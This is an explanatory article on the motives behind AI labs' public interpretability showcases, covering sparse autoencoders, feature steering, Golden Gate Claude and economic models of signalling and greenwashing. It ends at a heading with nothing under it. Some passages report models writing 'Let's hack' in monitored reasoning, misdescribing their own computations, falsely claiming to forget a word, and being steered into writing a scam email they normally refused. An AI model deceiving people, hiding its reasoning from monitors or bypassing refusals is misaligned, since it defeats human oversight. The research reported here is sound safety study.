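# Reputation, recruiting and regulation as motives for frontier laboratories' public interpretability work

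## What is an interpretability showcase?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, especially by examining the computations inside it. Most of this work appears in technical papers for other researchers. An interpretability showcase is a demonstration, publication or essay that a company produces to present the research to people outside the field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has produced several. Its main rivals, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini), also do interpretability research. A showcase can inform the public about safety work while also improving the company's image, attracting job applicants or impressing regulators, so an outsider cannot infer the motive from the showcase alone.

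### Why nobody can read a model's reasoning off its weights

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the model affects the others. A training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts these numbers until the model predicts well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher."

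The developer can look at every weight in the file but doesn't know what the weights do together. Studying what each of the model's neurons, its smallest computing units, responds to mostly fails to explain a language model. The OpenAI project's companion post, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, explains that each neuron connects to thousands of others and that most neurons seem to do many unrelated jobs. Researchers suspect that this is because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept can't have its own neuron. They call this superposition.

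Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that uses a model's weights and activations to try to explain what the model does.

### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, works out that the opposite of "small" is "large" when asked in English, French or Chinese. The example is simple enough to introduce all the basic vocabulary.

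As the model processes the word "small", each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations change with the input, so "hot" would produce different numbers, but the model's weights stay the same whatever the user types.

A feature is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. The list of numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where moving in one direction might mean "more to do with smallness" and in another "an antonym comes next". Such a space has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a model could hold more concepts than it has neurons without mixing them up too badly. This is a hypothesis, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

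Nobody knows in advance which directions matter, so researchers train a second network, with a simple two-layer design, to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the approximation of a set of activations x as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

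Here each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input (zero or more), n is the size of the dictionary, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ(x)‖dₙ‖)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second adds a penalty, scaled by λ, for every feature in use, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers hope to replace the thousands of unlabelled numbers for the word "small" with a short list of active features, one of which stands for small size. A person or another AI model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

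Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token (a word or word piece), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The features in the "small" example come from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in the model, while a cross-layer transcoder learns to replace the model's neurons across its layers. It also produces a large dictionary with few features active at once.

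Labels can be wrong, and steering is one way to test them. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to, or fixing, part of its activations while it runs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes turning features up and down to see whether the output changes as their labels suggest. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "small size" features with "heat" features that they had found using an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever of the three languages the question used. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features, it gave a synonym of "small" instead. This second swap required setting the synonym features unnaturally high, at six times their strength in an ordinary prompt, although the answer began to change at about four times.

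A circuit is a set of connected features that carry out a step of the computation. In this circuit, the features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, while a separate group tracks the language of the question and selects the right word for the answer. Of the 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active for all three versions of the question, which suggests one shared mechanism more than three parallel ones. The antonym features seem to work partly by changing the model's attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, but the researchers' method could not trace that step. They present this as a concrete weakness of their approach.

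### Two other ways to explain behaviour

A company that wants to understand its models can fund work other than interpretability, such as chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring means reading that text, usually with another AI system, to detect problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, explain why this can work. In the standard design of language model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, and misbehaving models have written things as plain as "Let's hack". But the text may leave out or misdescribe what the model computed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path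 and working out the last digit along another, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. Models also need no written reasoning to answer an easy question, such as what the opposite of "small" is. The method also seems to be becoming less effective. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported difficulties with their newest models. The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers improved monitorability by training for it directly, though they do not yet know how well the gains survive further training.

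Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour, such as which sentences led the model to pair "small" with "large". The direct test would be to delete one example, train the model again and compare, but this takes one training run per example, which is impractical for a large model. Influence functions approximate the answer with a formula, g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example), where each g records how a small change in the weights would alter the model's error on that text, and H describes how the error curves around the trained weights. An example scores highly when learning from it would have moved the weights in a way that also matters for the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on small models. They trained each model with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether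 influence functions identified those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace training data to a direction inside the model, such as an SAE feature, instead of a single test sentence. They report comparable accuracy with much less computation, so progress on features can help data attribution too.

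### Demos, illustrated papers and essays

Showcases come in three main kinds: public demos, illustrated papers and executive essays. One public demo was *Golden Gate Claude*, a chatbot that Anthropic steered into bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in most conversations and put online for 24 hours in May 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an illustrated paper that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025, includes interactive diagrams called attribution graphs. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that researchers must learn to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

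Much public interpretability work is not a showcase. Anthropic's list of its interpretability papers includes many short technical notes, with descriptions like "A small update on features and in-context learning", that few people outside the field will read. The company handled the March 2025 paper differently. On the same day, it published a plain-language summary of the findings, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which ended by inviting job applications, and Fortune ran a story by its AI editor, Kahn (2025), *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*. The paper is also a substantial piece of research, and "showcase" here refers only to the audience Anthropic sought.

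### What outsiders can count

Visible investment is the interpretability work that outsiders can observe through papers, demos, posts and job advertisements. Actual investment is the money, researchers' time and computing power that a company puts into interpretability. The two may differ greatly. In late November 2026 Anthropic's research site listed 35 posts on interpretability, 50 on alignment (there, work on understanding AI risks and keeping models honest and harmless) and 28 on economics. These counts are some evidence of what the company chooses to publish, but very weak evidence of its budgets, because one post may represent a week's work and another a year's.

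Outsiders mostly see what companies choose to release, and companies have reasons to hold back the rest. Even a detailed paper can leave out what a reader would need to estimate the cost of the work. Templeton and colleagues explain that, for safety and competitive reasons, they did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off certain plots. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features, the number of training steps and the size of the activations it has to reconstruct, so knowing that the largest dictionary had 34 million features is not enough to estimate its cost. Published papers also don't normally account for failed experiments or tools used only in-house. Chain-of-thought monitoring has a similar problem. Davies and Bearman found that companies' disclosures about it are voluntary and come mainly from private evaluations, which other people struggle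 to reproduce.

Judging by public work alone can make a company's investment in interpretability seem larger or smaller than it is. A demo that reuses finished research may attract a lot of attention for little extra money. A company that tests its models with interpretability tools but publishes nothing will appear to do no such work, and one that spends its money on chain-of-thought monitoring or data attribution will appear to do little to anyone who counts only papers about features and circuits.

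Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show different amounts of interpretability work, and concern about risk may not fully explain why. All three build models whose inner workings they cannot fully read, and all three have warned that their newest models' written reasoning is harder to rely on. If concern about such risks were the only motive, one might expect them to show roughly similar amounts of work. Amodei wrote in 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind "have some interpretability efforts" and urged them to do more. This is a competitor's judgement, but it reveals how Anthropic sees its own position.

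Anthropic's leaders may think interpretability will prevent more harm than their rivals think it will. Researchers at different companies can disagree in good faith about which methods will work. But the same pattern could come from a company that wants a reputation for safety, needs to recruit scientists who care about the subject, or hopes to shape regulation and win customers. In his essay, Amodei makes the safety case at length, and he also predicts a commercial advantage, mentions open positions on the interpretability team and asks governments to require companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing. One publication can serve all of these motives. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between companies each one explains when most of the evidence is material that the companies chose to publish.

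## How could an outsider tell reputational motives from safety motives?

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can work out what each motive would lead the company to do and then look at what it did. There are at least seven plausible explanations for why an AI company does interpretability research and shows it to the public:

- Expected safety value: its leaders think the research will help prevent harm from AI.
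- Branding: the work makes the company look careful to customers and the public.
- Hiring: the work attracts scientists and engineers.
- Regulatory signalling: the work persuades officials that the company is responsible, or influences the rules they write.
- Commercial use: the methods improve the company's products or make them easier to sell.
- Tractability: the research breaks down into projects that people can finish and judge.
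- Founders' scientific taste: the people who started the company find the subject interesting.

### Several payoffs from one programme

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24% of them, second to research on improving human feedback in training, at 39%. They expected interpretability to help with hiring, because technical people can recognise impressive work. Publishing may also save on wages, if the economist Scott Stern is right that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to do science. The three researchers expected interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers, most of whom would not notice technical progress, but this is less convincing for showcases, which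 exist to make that progress visible to people who would otherwise miss it.

Several jurisdictions were considering rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, and Delaney and colleagues point out that companies might fear that interpretability work would hasten such rules by making them practical. If the rules are coming anyway, however, a company that understands its models better than its rivals do would have an advantage. Concern about regulation could therefore lead one company to show more interpretability work and another to show less.

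Delaney and colleagues also suggest that the amount of interpretability research may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than general corporate incentives. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers in this category, although their results list 19. Amodei writes in his essay that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and that the founders decided to make it central to the new company. This history is good evidence of scientific taste, but it doesn't rule out a safety motive, since people often work on what they think is important.

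In *a rocket interpretability analogy*, an October 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that interpretability is popular because researchers can define projects clearly and quickly find out whether they worked, unlike in most research on aligning very capable AI. They also thought that laboratories' choices depend heavily on what appeals to research leaders and on which good researchers are available. Another participant called safety investment "a worthwhile political ploy to attract talent and look responsible to regulators". A third thought that young researchers choose interpretability partly because it trains them for well-paid engineering jobs. These are forum opinions, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence about any company.

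All seven explanations can be true of one programme, and different people within it can have different motives. The researcher may want to understand the model, the recruiter may want applicants, and the chief executive may want both, along with goodwill from legislators. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the work would continue if one of these benefits disappeared than to ask which motive is the real one.

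*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is a theoretical study of a company that provides an AI model and the firms that build products on it. It assumes that the provider suffers no direct reputational loss or legal liability when something goes wrong. Both sides may still invest in safety, because accidents are expensive for the firms and they will pay for a safer model. So a provider could have reason to do some safety work even without a reputational benefit. But it would do the work that customers will pay for, which may not include tracing circuits.

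### Spence's model of signalling

Economists have a standard account of when an action reveals something about the person who takes it. Spence (1973) developed it in *Job Market Signaling* for employers, who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them but can see their education, which the applicants chose and spent time, effort and money on.

In Spence's main example, Group I applicants are worth 1 to the employer and Group II applicants are worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but y units of it cost a Group I applicant y and a Group II applicant only y/2. The employer guesses that anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, belongs to Group II, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

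Given those wages, nobody has a reason to choose any level except zero or y*. More than y* brings no extra pay, and anything between zero and y* is wasted. A Group I applicant stays at zero if 1 > 2 − y*, which means that y* must be greater than 1. A Group II applicant acquires the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means that y* must be less than 2. The employer's guess therefore turns out to be correct whenever

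1 < y* < 2

In what economists call a separating equilibrium, two groups behave differently, so an audience can tell from their behaviour which group they belong to. This requires the signal to be easier to send for those who have the quality the audience cares about. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the audience would learn nothing.

Spence also found cases in which a signal persists without informing anyone. Suppose the employer assumes that applicants with less education than y* belong to Group I and that those at y* are an average mixture of the two groups. If y* is low enough, everyone gets that much education, because anyone who skipped it would lose more in wages than they saved. In this pooling equilibrium, the requirement looks like a test of quality but doesn't distinguish the two groups.

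Signalling in Spence's model doesn't require cynicism. Spence notes that a student "need not think of himself as signaling", and a scientist who cares only about safety can likewise signal without meaning to. But the model fits AI companies imperfectly. Spence wrote about markets with many signallers who appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. The few leading AI companies publish often, so one that misleads people now may be trusted less later. This gives them a reason to be truthful that Spence's job applicants lack.

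### A programme that costs 120 and a demo that costs 30

The same logic applies to a hypothetical choice between a research programme and a demo. Suppose being believed safe is worth 100 to any AI company, through easier hiring, friendlier regulators and more customers, and an interpretability programme costs 120. A company committed to safety gets 40 of internal value from the programme because it will act on the findings, while an uncommitted company gets only 10 because it will mostly ignore them.

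| | Committed company | Uncommitted company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed safe | 100 | 100 |
| Internal value of the programme | 40 | 10 |
| Cost of the programme | −120 | −120 |
| Net gain from the programme | 20 | −10 |
| Net gain from a demo costing 30, if the audience believes it | 70 | 70 |

Only the committed company gains from running the programme, so an audience that sees the programme can correctly infer commitment. In general, if the cost is C, the value of being believed is B, and the internal returns are V for a committed company and v for an uncommitted one, the signal separates them when

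C − V < B < C − v

Here that is 80 < 100 < 110.

The demo is worth staging for both companies, so the audience can't use it to judge whether a company is committed. A sensible audience would then stop paying the full 100 for it. If people think that half of all companies are committed, a company with a demo might get 50, while a company without one looks uncommitted and gets nothing. Both companies still stage the demo, since they each spend 30 on it and get 50.

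The programme can also stop being informative if the uncommitted company would gain from running it. That company would gain 5 if being believed safe became worth 115. Even at the original value of 100, it would gain 10 if interpretability became so useful for debugging products that the programme's internal value to it rose from 10 to 30. Spence made the same point about education, which may no longer distinguish anyone if it becomes so productive relative to its cost that everyone invests in it. Commercial success for interpretability would be good for the field, but it would make the research weaker evidence of a company's concern for safety.

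CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies a similar idea to AI in a brief on costly signals. It lists investment in more interpretable models as a "reducible cost", which a company pays up front and can partly recover later. In the example, the internal returns of 40 and 10 are the part recovered. The brief distinguishes this from "tying hands", where someone makes a public commitment and is penalised for breaking it. Amodei's statement that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 would tie the company's hands only if it would suffer for missing the target.

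The example assumes that the audience can tell a programme from a demo, which is hard to do without seeing budgets. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, calls this problem fakeability, the question of how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. She adds that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators may each read the same signal differently, and that its meaning can differ from what the sender intended. So a demo can give people an exaggerated idea of a company's safety work even if its makers were sincere. The researcher Stephen Casper has raised the charge of safety-washing about Anthropic, meaning that a company presents work as making AI safer chiefly to improve its image. Evidence that a demo misled people is not enough to establish such a charge, because it does not show that anyone meant to mislead them.

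### Telling the truth selectively

A company can also mislead by publishing only true things. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define greenwashing as disclosing good news about a firm's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad news, so the firm looks better than it is. One of their examples is the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Another is a US programme in which electric utilities could choose to report individual projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose.

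In their model, a firm has two activities. Each either succeeds and is worth u, or fails and is worth a smaller amount, d. The manager might not yet know the outcomes when it is time to report, and can't lie but can leave things out. An activist investigates any firm that reports one success and omits the other outcome. With probability α, the activist discovers what the manager knew. If this reveals that the manager hid a failure, the firm suffers a penalty P.

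If there is no penalty, a manager who knows of one success and one failure always reports the success and hides the failure. Hiding the failure gains the firm at most u − d, so an expected penalty αP of at least that much ends the practice. With a smaller penalty, the choice depends on what people already expect of the firm. If they expect little, reporting both is attractive, because the success is a pleasant surprise and people already expected the failure. If they expect a great deal, the success adds little and the manager prefers to report neither. Firms with middling prospects are therefore the most tempted to greenwash by reporting only the success.

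Lyon and Maxwell find no simple relationship between how well a firm performs and how much it discloses. Pressure from activists reduces greenwashing, but it can also make some firms that perform well "clam up", especially those that don't fully know their own results. Counting papers therefore may not show whether an AI company that publishes little interpretability research has poor results, or has good results and fears criticism.

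A laboratory might also withhold findings because it is worried about competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn people. A warning helps defenders but also suggests to rivals how advanced the laboratory's research is, which may lead them to speed up. More advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. The model concerns dangerous capabilities rather than interpretability, but a detailed account of how a leading model works could create the same problem. Delaney and colleagues regard mechanistic interpretability as relatively unproblematic to publish, which suggests that the problem is smaller for interpretability than for, say, research on defending models against attack.

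Outsiders can audit interpretability claims about a private model only to a limited extent, because they can't rerun the experiments without its weights. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, weak auditing (a low α) makes selective disclosure more attractive. Their model also implies that when everyone knows a firm measures its own performance well, people read its silence as bad news, which puts pressure on the firm to reveal everything. The more an AI company advertises its internal testing, the less plausible it is that the company has no disappointing results to report.

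Measuring selective disclosure requires considering how important each disclosure is. The research described in LSE (2016) looked for companies that revealed many minor environmental indicators but left out the consequential ones. It found that scrutiny from civil society was among the main influences on whether companies did this. The equivalent for interpretability would be a company that publishes many charming features of its model but leaves out how often its methods miss dangerous behaviour.

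### Acting before the regulators do

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this in three steps. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under the resulting rules. If the voluntary cuts are large enough, consumers are better off accepting them than paying to lobby for more.

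This works only when consumers' cost of organising is moderate. If it is very high, they will not organise anyway, so firms don't need to make cuts, and if it is very low, the cuts needed to keep them out of politics may be too expensive. If the theory applies to AI, voluntary effort should be greatest when regulation is a real threat but not yet certain.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, although no regulation covered those chemicals at the time. The researchers used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and corrected statistically for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join. States with proportionally more members had lower releases. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on how voters, activists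 and government officials respond to voluntary action by companies. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict environmental regulation, most of all when every company in an industry took part.

A company that hopes to forestall rules therefore has a reason to want its competitors to join in. Amodei's appeal to OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability fits this theory and a sincere concern about safety equally well. Forestalling rules is also not always harmful. Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, both firms and consumers do better with voluntary cuts than they would have after a political fight, and releases of the toxic chemicals did fall. Whether voluntary interpretability work reduces any risk is likewise a separate question from why the company did it.

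### Five predictions

An observation helps distinguish two motives only if it is more likely under one than the other. A company would publish an impressive result under almost any of the seven explanations, so publishing one does little to distinguish them. Five other kinds of behaviour are more informative.

A company that wants interpretability to prevent harm should publish negative results, because outside researchers need to know which methods fail, whereas a company interested mainly in branding should prefer to leave them out. Hiring complicates this test, since good scientists may respect a laboratory that admits its failures. A laboratory can report failures in the technical paper to recruit specialists and still protect its brand by omitting them from the version the public reads, so it helps to compare the two. A negative result about a competitor's favourite technique is weaker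 evidence of a safety motive, because publishing it does the publisher no harm.

Outsiders can distinguish people who intend to use a method from people who want to display or enjoy it by checking whether they compare it with simple baselines. Before spending heavily on SAEs to detect deception, for instance, a company should check whether asking another model to read the output works as well. Both safety and commercial use give it a reason to check. Branding gives it no such reason, and neither does scientific taste, since a method can be fascinating even if a cheaper one works better. This test can't separate safety motives from commercial ones, but the choice of task might, because detecting sabotage is mainly a safety problem, while reducing customers' complaints is mainly a commercial one.

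If safety is an important motive, the company should also use its methods on new models before releasing them and let the findings change what it does. Hiring, taste and tractability don't require this. Regulatory signalling gives a company reason to report that it ran the tests, so an interpretability section in a safety report is weak evidence of a safety motive. Delaying a release or retraining a model in response to the findings is much stronger evidence, because the company has to give something up to do it.

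A company's response to a disappointing method is also evidence of its motives. A company motivated by safety should move money to whatever now looks most likely to reduce risk, even if that work is dull and hard to illustrate. A company may instead persist because its founders love the subject or because its public image depends on it. Researchers drawn to the method because it was tractable would move to the next area with clear problems and quick results, whether or not it matters more for safety. Persistence alone is ambiguous, because research often fails for years before it works. A company is easier to judge if it said in advance what would count as failure.

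Finally, outsiders can check whether the timing of the work matches the audience a company wants to reach. If regulatory signalling matters most, showcases should become more common when legislators are considering rules and less common afterwards. If hiring matters most, they should follow recruitment drives and emphasise the skills the company needs. Scientific taste should produce a steadier flow. Environmental reporting offers some precedent. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* found that firms were more likely to greenwash if they were expanding or needed regulators to approve a new project. Lyon, one of the researchers, said that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely." Timing can mislead, however, since a safety-minded company would also have good reason to speak up when legislators are paying attention.

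### Three companies and seven explanations

It would be convenient to end with a percentage for each motive, but the evidence cannot supply one. Suppose somebody scored each company on all seven explanations and wrote its visible interpretability work, W, as

W = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Each x is a company's score on one explanation, each b is that explanation's weight, and a is a baseline. Three companies give only three equations for eight unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. Some would give safety a large weight and hiring none, and others would do the reverse. Even with only two explanations, and so three unknowns, the equation would normally fit all three companies exactly, whether or not the explanations were right.

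Maxwell and colleagues could do better because they observed many states over six years, and pressure from conservation groups varied among those states. Collecting more years of data on three AI companies would help only somewhat. The founders' interests hardly change from year to year, so there is little variation for estimating their effect. Other factors change together. A company may grow, hire, raise money and begin lobbying in the same year, and any of these could cause a rise in showcases that year.

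Even someone who could read every executive's mind would have trouble assigning each motive a percentage of the work. In the invented example, the committed company gains 20 from its programme. Without the value of being believed safe it would lose 80, and without the internal value it would lose 20, so it would cancel the programme in either case. None of the work would remain without reputation, so in that sense reputation is responsible for all of it, and the same is true of internal value. If each payoff alone had exceeded the cost, the company would have kept the programme after losing either one, and by the same reasoning neither would be responsible for any of the work.

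An outsider can still learn something from a single case in which one incentive changes and the others stay roughly the same. If a law required every company to disclose how it uses interpretability, a company would gain less credit with regulators for disclosing it. If the company then kept testing its models in ways the law did not require, regulatory signalling could not fully explain that testing.

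## What did Golden Gate Claude show?

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* and, within three days, let the public talk to a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every conversation. The demo reused one result from the large research project described in the paper. Together, the paper and demo are good evidence that researchers can find a feature in a commercial model and alter it to change the model's behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that this controls a model better than simpler methods do. On the day the paper came out, one critic argued that Anthropic was overselling its interpretability work.

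### From a toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months earlier, Anthropic's researchers had used SAEs to find understandable features in a one-layer language model. The main worry afterwards was that the method would fail on large models and so have no practical use for safety. Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using.

They took activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAE calculates the strength of each feature as

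fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the list of activations, and the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns. Any result below zero becomes zero, so most features can be off at once.

In training, the researchers gave the penalty for active features a weight (λ) of 5. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. Without the length factor, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

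Nobody knows the right balance between this penalty and the one for inaccurate reconstruction, because neither measures whether people can understand the features, which is what the researchers want. Templeton and colleagues used the combined score as a stand-in, since dictionaries that scored well tended to contain understandable features. The score improved predictably with more computing power, which helped them plan the largest run. The share of features that never became active rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which was left with about 12 million working features.

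### Finding the bridge

There were too many features to read through all 12 million, so the researchers mostly searched by giving the model text about a concept and looking at which features responded. The feature that responded most strongly to the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" was number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. Anthropic later used this feature in the demo. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. So "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is a convenient name for the best match among several features that respond to the bridge.

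To check the label, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations all fitted the label well, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers also tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and this feature was the most active on average in each one.

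Anthropic's researchers had more trouble measuring whether a feature responds whenever its concept comes up than whether it responds only to that concept. Missed cases matter little for a bridge feature, but a feature for lying that missed half of a model's lies would make a poor lie detector.

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and three others for this test because their meanings were simple, and they warn that the four are not representative of the whole dictionary. They also picked 100 features and 100 neurons at random and found the features considerably easier to interpret on average.

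### Ten times the maximum

A feature could respond to every mention of the bridge and still have no effect on what the model writes. The researchers used steering to find out. They split the activations into the part that the SAE could rebuild and a leftover error, fixed the bridge feature at a chosen strength c, and added the error back unchanged. The new activations are

x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

where f(x) is the feature's normal strength and d is its direction. The rest of the model then carries on from x′ instead of x. The researchers made this change at every token.

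In the paper's example, c is 10 times the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training text. The bridge feature is normally off when somebody asks for a love story, so steering adds c × d to the activations at every token. At this setting, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Steering a feature usually produced interesting effects only at strengths outside the range seen in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related features normally activate together, whereas steering changes only one. Setting a feature to around 100 times its maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

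This experiment is good evidence that the feature can control behaviour. The researchers had labelled the feature by looking only at text that activated it, and the label correctly predicted what would happen when they turned it on in unrelated conversations, a prediction that could have failed. It's less clear what the feature does at normal strength, for instance when a tourist asks for directions. The experiment set it to ten times its highest natural level, which may have caused effects that it never has in ordinary use.

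### Twenty-four hours in public

The paper came out on 21 May 2024, and the demo was online by 24 May. Visitors to Claude's website reached it by clicking a bridge logo. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how strongly it had turned up the feature, but it gave some typical answers. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic took the demo down after 24 hours.

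The company said its goal was to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". It stressed that it had not instructed the model to pretend to be a bridge or given it extra training, and described the steering as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This is a reasonable description of the method, which alters one feature and leaves the weights unchanged. The effects were less precise, since the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. In an on-screen notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied into a blog post, the company warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

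Willison called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". Asked to name a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate", and its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels involved pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. Louapre (2025) recalls in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* that people shared such conversations widely on social media. Louapre, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, tried to make an open model bring up the Eiffel Tower in the same way and found steering with SAEs harder than expected.

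The New York Times covered the paper on the day of its release. On 31 May the technology podcast Hard Fork interviewed Anthropic researcher Josh Batson about the bridge experiment. The description of the episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), calls the experiment "a major breakthrough" in understanding how language models work.

The demo added little scientifically to the paper, which already contained the steering result, but it let people ask their own questions. Anthropic chose the feature but could not choose which answers the public saw, so the demo was harder to fake than a page of selected examples. It was as weak a signal of commitment to safety as the hypothetical demo costing 30, because the expensive research was already finished.

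### Warnings for readers of the paper

Templeton and colleagues also steered features more obviously connected to safety. When they set a feature for unsafe code to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. When they set a scam-email feature to 10 times its maximum, it wrote a scam email of a kind it normally refused to write.

In another experiment, on honesty, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely replied that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers fixed the feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information.

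The researchers wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". Having a feature for lying does not mean that a model lies, since it may have learned the feature from stories about liars. The researchers also thought they had probably found only a small fraction of the model's features. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Finding every feature with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had taken.

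The demo's announcement was more upbeat than the paper. In it, Anthropic said that the same techniques could alter features related to dangerous code, crime and deception, and that it believed further research could make AI models safer. The announcement omitted the researchers' statement that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. It did not contradict the paper, though, and it linked to it, so readers could find the warnings. This is a mild case of the selective disclosure that Lyon and Maxwell describe.

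In a recruitment notice at the end of the paper, the interpretability team gave its size as 18 people and called hiring one of its top priorities. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thanked Anthropic's communications team for supporting "public scientific communication" and its policy team for help with a two-page policy summary. Anthropic therefore prepared material for job applicants, the public and policymakers. That doesn't establish that it did the research to reach them, since a company would want all of them to hear about a result it considered important.

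### Casper's ten predictions

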